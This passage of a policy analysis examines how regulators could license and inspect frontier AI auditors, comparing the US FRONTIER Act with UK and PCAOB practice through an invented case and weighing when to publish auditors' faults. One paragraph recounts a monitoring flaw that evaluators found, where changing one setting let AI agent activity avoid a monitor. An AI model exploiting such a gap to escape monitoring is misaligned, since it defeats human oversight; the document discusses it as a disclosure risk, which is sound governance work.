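The first option is to pay independent researchers to study how many audits take place and how good the audits and auditors are, and to publish the results. AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would provide the money. This could start without a new law, but the researchers would have no legal right to open an auditor's files, so they would need permission from the auditor and probably from the developer too. The FRC had a similar problem when it tried to publish individual inspection reports, because it needed consent from both the audit firm and the audited company. Money from AI companies would also create a conflict of interest, because the companies would be helping to pay for judgments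 on the auditors they had hired. Insurers have a better reason to want accurate assessments, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk.

The second proposal is for policymakers to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" like the PCAOB. It could punish auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. A separate proposal would set up the accreditation programme, with certificates for different levels and specialities.

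An independent non-profit could probably hire specialists and update its standards faster than a government department. But a government that could replace most of its board, as the SEC has done at the PCAOB, could still make it stricter or more lenient for political reasons, without changing its standards.

Assessments under the first proposal would be public. The paper's executive summary outlines the second proposal, covering the new body's legitimacy, powers and speed, but not which of its findings it would publish. The PCAOB is an awkward model here, because legislators who copied all of it would also copy its 12-month secrecy rule. By the paper's definition, a model more than a year behind the best is no longer at the frontier, so a weakness in an auditor's methods could stay secret until many of the models the auditor had checked were out of date.

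At AAL-3, one of the four levels, an oversight body would receive the auditor's full report and could inspect the audit itself. The descriptions of AAL-1 and AAL-2, the only levels auditors can reach soon, do not include this check, so those audits would depend on the proposed regulator for inspection.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed plan for government oversight of AI auditors is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill (H.R. 9925) that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require two different checks by outsiders.

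| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| **Which developers** | "Large": over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | "Very large": over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months |
| **Main question** | Did the developer follow its own published safety framework? | Are the framework and the developer's practices good enough to control catastrophic risk? |
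| **Frequency** | Every year | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |
| **Who does it** | Any competent third party with no financial interest in the developer, or the developer in it | An independent verification organization (IVO) with a federal licence |

"Catastrophic risk" broadly means the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The developer must reduce this risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh it.

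That is a much vaguer test than the accounting rules financial auditors apply. Two careful IVOs could disagree about whether a model passes, and an inspector might struggle to prove either wrong.

Only IVOs would need a licence. Very large developers would have both checks, but other large developers would have only the compliance audit, and the bill does not assign anyone to inspect the auditors who do it.

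**Licences and conflicts of interest.** The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license IVOs and have 180 days to write the rules for them. An applicant would have to submit a plan covering its tests and methods, how it would update them, how it would prescribe corrective action, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Expert panels would advise on these decisions.

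IVOs would have to report where their money comes from and audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. But the developer would still hire the IVO, and presumably choose and pay it. For compliance audits, the bill forbids payment that depends on the result, but it has no such clause for IVOs and leaves the details of their conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary. The bill seems to have been written with this problem in mind, since it would require the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to report every year on anything that threatens IVOs' independence.

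The Under Secretary could do much of what the FRC's inspectors do. IVOs would have to keep their reports and supporting materials for at least five years and hand them over on request. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. Such an assessment would go further than a British inspection, which does not repeat the audit.

However, the bill does not require regular inspections or provide for grades. The PCAOB must inspect the largest US audit firms every year, whereas an Under Secretary with a small budget or little interest could go years without inspecting an IVO's files.

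Under the bill, IVOs would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, whereas the PCAOB sends a draft of its inspection report to the audit firm first. The developer would therefore have less chance to get a finding removed before officials saw it, unless the IVO informally showed the developer a draft.

**Revocation.** The Under Secretary's rules would have to make revocation mandatory in several situations:

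- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- It loses its independence from the AI industry.
- A model it verified fails to keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.
- New technology makes its methods obsolete.
- It fails to comply with its obligations under the bill's section on verification.

Under an exception to the rule about failed models, an IVO could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. This is fair, but it gives IVOs a reason to recommend every precaution they can think of, much as some financial auditors over-document their files. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so the rule about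 obsolete methods could matter often.

The last ground for revocation doesn't specify how serious a breach must be. Read literally, it could allow an IVO to lose its licence for submitting one report late. If only two or three IVOs existed, an Under Secretary would be reluctant to close one and leave a developer without a verifier. The rules could also require corrective action, which would probably be more useful than revocation. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that break the verification rules, but none for IVOs.

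Courts would provide little extra discipline. People harmed by a catastrophe could sue the IVO that had assessed the model, but only over a death or serious injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, because a single lawsuit after a disaster could bankrupt a small verifier, and few would apply for licences if they faced that risk. But these limits would leave the Under Secretary as almost the only check on careless work. Kingman had a similar worry about British auditors, whom investors could rarely sue.

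### What the public would learn about a bad verifier

The FRONTIER Act would tell the public a good deal about developers and very little about the quality of the IVOs that check them.

| Information | What the bill requires |
|---|---|
| An IVO's regular report on a developer | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days |
| An IVO's warning that an earlier conclusion no longer holds | The IVO tells the developer and the Under Secretary within seven days; no publication |
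| An IVO's supporting materials | The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can see them; no publication |
| An IVO's plan and methods, as submitted for its licence | No publication |
| Faults that the Under Secretary finds in an IVO's work | No publication |
| The refusal or revocation of a licence, and the reasons | No publication |
| The number, capacity and independence of IVOs | The GAO reports to two congressional committees every year |

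Each regular report would describe the scope of the work, the methods, any limits on the IVO's access and any serious weaknesses at the developer. The public copy could leave out trade secrets, security details and certain other sensitive information, but it would have to explain the redactions. Outside experts could use these reports to spot some poor work, such as a failure to test for an obvious danger. But they could not tell whether the IVO had ignored evidence in its own files, which is the kind of fault that inspectors find.

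Strikingly, developers do not have to publish an IVO's warnings about its earlier conclusions. If an IVO reports in January that a developer is controlling its risks, then discovers in February that this was wrong, it must tell the government within a week. But the public might go on relying on the January report until the next one, which could be due in July and appear in August.

The Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records, would not help much. The bill exempts assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials that the Under Secretary receives under the verification rules. A letter revoking a licence might fall outside that exemption, but a requester would first have to know the letter existed. The bill requires a public list of large developers but not of licensed IVOs.

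Even so, the bill has no equivalent of the PCAOB's secrecy rule. It does not forbid the Under Secretary from publishing criticisms of an IVO, and the rules on licensing and oversight could provide for publication. One official, the Under Secretary, would therefore largely decide whether the public learned about bad verifiers.

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only its introduction and referral to two House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. There is no sign that the Act had passed the House by early December, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

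### Standards bodies, the UK and the states

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, already sets requirements for one kind of AI auditor, organisations that certify companies' AI management systems (their policies and procedures for using or developing AI responsibly). National accreditation bodies can use it to decide whether a certifier is competent and impartial. But a certifier could meet the standard without being able to test whether a frontier model would help someone make a weapon.

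The British government's plans are also at an early stage, and deal more with establishing an AI assurance profession than with inspecting its work. In September 2025 the government proposed bringing together experts to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for people who provide AI assurance, which could later lead to professional certification.

The American accounting profession has started to move into AI too. Desai describes a joint offering by the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, and the company AIUC. It combines an established type of examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The PCAOB inspects audits of listed companies and brokers, so a firm's inspection results would be poor evidence about its work on AI. If large accounting firms take up such work, people may wrongly assume that the PCAOB checks it.

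The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and fund them. This would address the payment problem more directly than a licence would, because an evaluator would no longer need to please the developer to get paid.

Three states passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition. Illinois requires frontier developers to have an annual independent audit and sets rules on access and publication. Virginia told a state commission to study how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. California passed two laws. One creates a registry of AI auditors, run by a public agency, and bans unregistered auditors from offering AI audits. The other asks the state to develop standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs). Stan reports that California is to certify verifiers by 2028.

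The FRONTIER Act would override some of this by stopping states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in several areas, including outside audits of catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the Illinois law as one of the Act's targets. California's registry might survive because it puts obligations on auditors rather than developers, in which case California and the federal government could both be checking the same auditors.

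## Publishing or withholding findings about AI auditors

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. One of the four, METR, also works inside Anthropic.

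These arrangements have started a debate about what evaluators may publish about AI developers. Far fewer people have discussed what an inspector should publish about the evaluators, or about the licensed auditors that may follow them. This section uses an invented case to compare the British and American designs with one that releases information in stages. The case, its dates and any argument without a named source are inferences from company audit, not positions taken in the AI debate.

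### An invented case

Suppose a country has five frontier AI developers and four licensed auditors called Ash, Beech, Cedar and Elm. Every developer must have an audit every six months. Ash audits Developers 1 and 2, and the other three auditors have one client each. A public inspector examines two of each auditor's audits a year. For Ash, it picks one audit of each client.

In January 2028 Ash reports that Developer 1's safeguards adequately prevent its newest model from helping people carry out cyberattacks. The evidence is the developer's own tests, in which the model refused 99% of harmful requests. To get its licence, Ash had promised to rerun a sample of such tests and read the model's answers. On 1 June the inspector finds that Ash did neither and copied the 99% figure into its report.

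People are using the model, and nobody knows yet whether the figure is wrong. The developer may have tested its safeguards thoroughly, or it may have used requests so crude that any model would refuse them.

### UK-style tallies

If the inspector follows the FRC's practice, it discusses the fault with Ash in June and decides on a low grade. Around September 2028, it sends a confidential report to Ash and to the Developer 1 board committee that oversees the audit. Developer 1 can then rerun the tests or ask Ash to do so.

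Developer 2's board receives a separate report on its own audit, which was good. That report does not mention Ash's carelessness elsewhere, although Ash may have been equally careless in the Developer 2 audits that the inspector did not inspect.

The public learns nothing until July 2029, when the inspector publishes its yearly results. They show that one of Ash's two inspected audits was satisfactory, while each of the other auditors had two out of two. If the inspector also described each auditor's main weaknesses, as the FRC does for the six largest accounting firms, readers would learn that Ash relied too much on developers' own tests. By July 2029, 13 months have passed since the inspector found the fault, and Developer 1 has probably replaced the model.

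### US-style secrecy until a deadline

The PCAOB would put Ash's failure to check the test results in the public part of its inspection report, because it is a fault in one audit. The report would call Developer 1 "Developer A". If the inspector also found that Ash has no procedure to make its staff rerun tests, the PCAOB would keep that finding secret at first, because it is a criticism of Ash's quality controls.

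On the PCAOB's present timetable, the inspector would date its report 31 March 2029 and publish the first part by the end of June. Ash would have until 31 March 2030 to address the criticism of its quality controls, and the inspector would decide between July and December 2030 whether Ash had done enough. If Ash had written a good procedure and begun to follow it, the inspector would never publish the criticism.

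The inspector would not tell Developer 1 any of this. The developer would have to ask Ash, or have a contract that requires Ash to disclose it.

This design gives Ash a strong reason to improve its later audits. But the 12-month rule doesn't cover the model that people are already using, so a separate rule would have to require someone to retest it. Ash might rerun a sample of tests in days or weeks, whereas hiring people and changing its procedures could take months, so a single deadline is likely to be too long for the tests or too short for the procedures.

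### Publication in stages

A staged design sends the information first to the people who can reduce the danger. An inspector could borrow the deadlines that the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act sets for auditors' findings about developers. An auditor would have seven days to warn that an earlier conclusion no longer holds, and 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce about an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model.

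In the invented case, the inspector would notify the government and both of Ash's clients by 8 June 2028, or sooner if the danger seemed imminent. Developer 1 would learn which tests Ash had failed to check. Developer 2 competes with Developer 1, so its notice would describe only Ash's mistake and not Developer 1's model. Both developers could start retesting immediately.

Ash and Developer 1 would have two weeks to reply. In a summary published on 1 July, the inspector would name them both, describe the mistake in general terms, and say whether readers could still rely on Ash's January conclusion. If Developer 1 had confirmed the 99% under the inspector's supervision by then, the inspector could include that. This would preserve part of the American incentive, because a quick repair would make the summary less damaging.

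The inspector would publish its full report on 1 December, leaving out only details that were still dangerous. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, explain the advantages of summaries and detailed reports when the findings concern a developer. A summary takes less work to prepare and exposes less sensitive information, but outsiders cannot judge the evidence behind it. A detailed report lets them judge that evidence and can teach other evaluators how to find similar weaknesses. With the full report, Beech, Cedar and Elm could check whether they had made the same mistake as Ash.

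| Who learns | UK-style tallies | US-style secrecy | Staged publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | June 2028 | June 2028 | June 2028 |
| Developer 1 | September 2028, in a confidential report | Only if Ash tells it | By 8 June 2028 |
| Developer 2 | July 2029, from the tally | June 2029, from an unnamed description | By 8 June 2028, as a warning about Ash's methods |
| Government agencies outside the inspector | No deadline for a warning | No deadline for a warning | Within 72 hours or seven days |
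| The public | July 2029, as a tally | June 2029, as an unnamed description; the criticism of Ash's controls in late 2030 or never | Summary on 1 July 2028; full report on 1 December |

The main drawback of the staged design is a higher risk of mistakes. For example, Ash may in fact have rerun the tests and stored the results in a system that the inspector had not searched. The inspector could withdraw the early notices, which would be private and provisional, but it would have only a month to do so before the public saw the summary. American accounting firms get 30 days just to respond to a draft report, and can then ask the SEC for a review. An inspector working this fast would sometimes have to publish corrections.

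### Where the analogy with company audit fails

Tallies of so few audits are of little use. For Ash's one satisfactory audit out of two, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 9% to 91%. Even two out of two gives an interval of 34% to 100%. With two inspections a year, an auditor that does 90% of its audits well would have at least one bad result in 19% of years, and one that does half of them well would get a perfect score in 25% of years. At that rate, Ash would need seven years to reach the 14 inspections that BDO had in one cycle.

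The inspector would see every audit that Beech, Cedar and Elm did that year. Their tallies would be complete for the year but still weak evidence of how well the firms would do their next audits. A description is much more useful than a tally here, because a reader can learn from a single clear account of what Ash did wrong.

Leaving out names would not protect anyone for long either. Developer 2 knows that its own inspected audit was good, so it can deduce from Ash's tally that Developer 1's was bad. Other readers would narrow the bad audit down to two companies. If the fault had been at Beech, Cedar or Elm, which account for six of the eight inspected audits, everyone would know which developer was involved. Anonymity could also harm Developer 2, because some customers would wrongly suspect it. The staged summary should therefore name Developer 1.

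Findings about AI auditors may also be dangerous to publish, because they can reveal security flaws in a way that a finding about a poor test of goodwill does not. Charnock and colleagues describe a flaw that METR found in March 2026, when it spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. One monitoring system covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so changing a single setting was enough to avoid it. An inspector that published such a detail before the company fixed the flaw would be giving readers instructions for escaping the monitor.

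*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and notes that publishing audit information can endanger intellectual property and national security. One of its cases is cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, which is in some ways a closer parallel to frontier AI than company accounts are. The paper rates the information in those audits as highly sensitive. But public bodies judge the audits and also check the auditors, so the secrecy does not leave the public dependent on a private firm chosen by the plant's owner. If a country copied the secrecy without the public auditors, the public would have to rely on a firm chosen by the company it audits, without seeing what that firm found.

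AI also changes much faster than accounting. If a developer released a new model every two months, it would release six during a 12-month repair period, and Ash's weak procedure could affect the audits of all of them.

An inspector would also have few agreed standards to grade against. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that no set of criteria for frontier AI audits was universally accepted, and that existing criteria were not detailed enough. In September, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it.

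Ash's mistake is easier to judge, because Ash promised to rerun some tests and did not. An early inspector could concentrate on faults like this, where an auditor has departed from its own plan. Auditors might respond by writing modest plans that they could easily follow, so whoever granted the licences would have to reject weak ones.

An AI inspector would have one advantage over the FRC, which does not repeat the audits it inspects and often cannot tell whether the accounts were right. The AI inspector could give the same model the same requests, or harder ones, and might know within days whether Ash's conclusion was sound. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a separate auditor with equivalent access could redo some audits. The developer would have to keep the old version of the model, and results might vary between runs, but the inspector could still tell whether a carelessly audited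 model was safe or dangerous. The public summary would be far more useful if it included the results of these repeat tests.

### The case for openness

If developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors have a reason to be lenient. Stein and colleagues note that auditors in general may go easy on a company so that it will choose them again. Brundage and colleagues argue that banning payments that depend on the result would not be enough, because an auditor might still think that a favourable report would bring more work or better access. They note that other professions often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. None of the invented auditors could meet that limit from frontier work alone, because even one that earned equal fees from all five developers would get 20% from each.

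Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation. Accenture has many other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic, but it would still have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

Publication would give auditors a reason to be strict that did not come from their clients. But a developer that wanted an easy audit could use the findings to choose a lenient auditor. Some companies involved in accounting misconduct do seem to avoid auditors who might expose them. Publishing Ash's mistake would therefore help only if insurers, large customers or the government stopped accepting Ash's reports. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which favours public reporting, similarly warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if findings on developers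 carry little weight in decisions about how companies build AI.

The people at risk also have less choice than investors do. A shareholder who loses money after a bad audit chose to buy the shares and could have spread the risk across many companies. If Developer 1's model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the patients may never have used the model or heard of Ash.

Most patients could do nothing useful with a report on Ash. The hospital could use it to strengthen its defences, but a detailed private warning from the government would probably help more. This is a good reason to notify the government first. It does not justify withholding the report from the public permanently, because the public would then depend entirely on the government to act.

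Publishing findings makes it easier to see when the regulator is weak. Suppose the inspector only sends Ash a polite letter, and six months later someone uses Developer 1's model in a serious cyberattack. If the letter were secret, outsiders might never find out that the inspector had known about the unchecked tests. A dated public summary would let them compare what the inspector knew with what it did.

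But publication cannot expose an inspector that never looks for faults or gives everyone good grades. It might even encourage such behaviour, since an inspector with no findings has nothing to explain later. Independently regrading some files and publishing the results would partly remedy this. Brundage and colleagues propose measuring auditors in a similar way, by whether they reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

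Another argument for openness about auditors applies when developers keep their own information secret. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the report, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to keep out confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

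When a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the missing evidence, Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to provide it. White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. White also summarised METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Outsiders have to accept most of this important claim on trust.

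An inspector could reduce the problem without revealing any secrets by reading the full evidence, judging whether METR's work was careful, and publishing a short opinion. Outsiders have a greater need to know how good an auditor is when the developer redacts more. METR did something similar for Anthropic in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which examined the complete version of a report that Anthropic had published with redactions and discussed both the redactions and the argument. The public would still have to trust the inspector, but unlike METR, the inspector would not need Anthropic's permission to see the evidence.

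### The case for confidentiality

People may say less if they expect their words to be published. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer's employees might censor themselves around evaluators, or move sensitive discussions out of their view. An auditor's employees could behave the same way around an inspector. Suppose Ash's lead auditor wanted to check the tests, but Developer 1 was slow to hand over the data and her boss was afraid of losing the client. That is probably the most useful thing the inspector could learn, but the auditor would be much less likely to say it if her account would appear in a public report.

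But the file alone showed that Ash had not rerun the tests, so the inspector could publish that fault and keep the interview confidential. The public would then learn what Ash did wrong before learning why. That is a reasonable compromise if the inspector uses the explanation to demand the right fix.

Access is a more serious concern while audits are voluntary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it instead gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. A developer might show evaluators less if an inspector could later publish what was in their files. Charnock and colleagues also expect developers to be less willing to host evaluators who will publish detailed reports. They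 describe a possible "exit clause" that would let a developer block publication of the findings but not disclosure that the review took place. Such a clause might persuade more companies to take part, but a developer could use it to hide the findings the public most needed.

There is some evidence that an evaluator can publicly criticize a developer without ending their relationship. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that a February 2026 report by Anthropic did not adequately support its claim that a certain catastrophic risk was very low. Anthropic kept working with METR and announced in October that a METR team was getting employee-like access. This is one company, though, and its chief executive had just made a public promise about evaluators. Another developer might respond to criticism by choosing a friendlier evaluator.

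A law could largely remove the problem. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to give their licensed auditors timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, with fines for refusing. A developer could still be unhelpful in small ways, but it could no longer threaten to end the audits.

Security is the best reason for withholding details, and sometimes for delaying even a summary. If Developer 1 retests its model in June 2028 and finds the safeguards easy to defeat, an announcement on 1 July could attract attackers before the company has fixed the safeguards, so the inspector should be able to postpone publication. But the sentence "Ash did not rerun the developer's tests" contains no technical secret, and it will be safe to publish once the safeguards work or the model is no longer in use. Each postponement should therefore have an end date and a written reason. Otherwise,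 an inspector could keep extending it to avoid embarrassing itself, Ash or Developer 1.

Somebody also has to decide what to remove from the full report. For METR's November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Charnock and colleagues propose much narrower rights, under which a developer could remove sensitive details but not findings that were merely unfavourable, and the evaluator would state whether the redactions affected its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration for disputes. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials and the attorneys general of participating states challenge redactions that seemed too broad. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would then have 30 days to review each challenged redaction.

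That procedure would work less well for findings about auditors, because the Under Secretary would also license and oversee them. A report on Ash might reveal that the Under Secretary had approved a weak plan or ignored an earlier warning. An official outside the Under Secretary's office who was cleared to read the full file would be a better judge of what the public could safely see.
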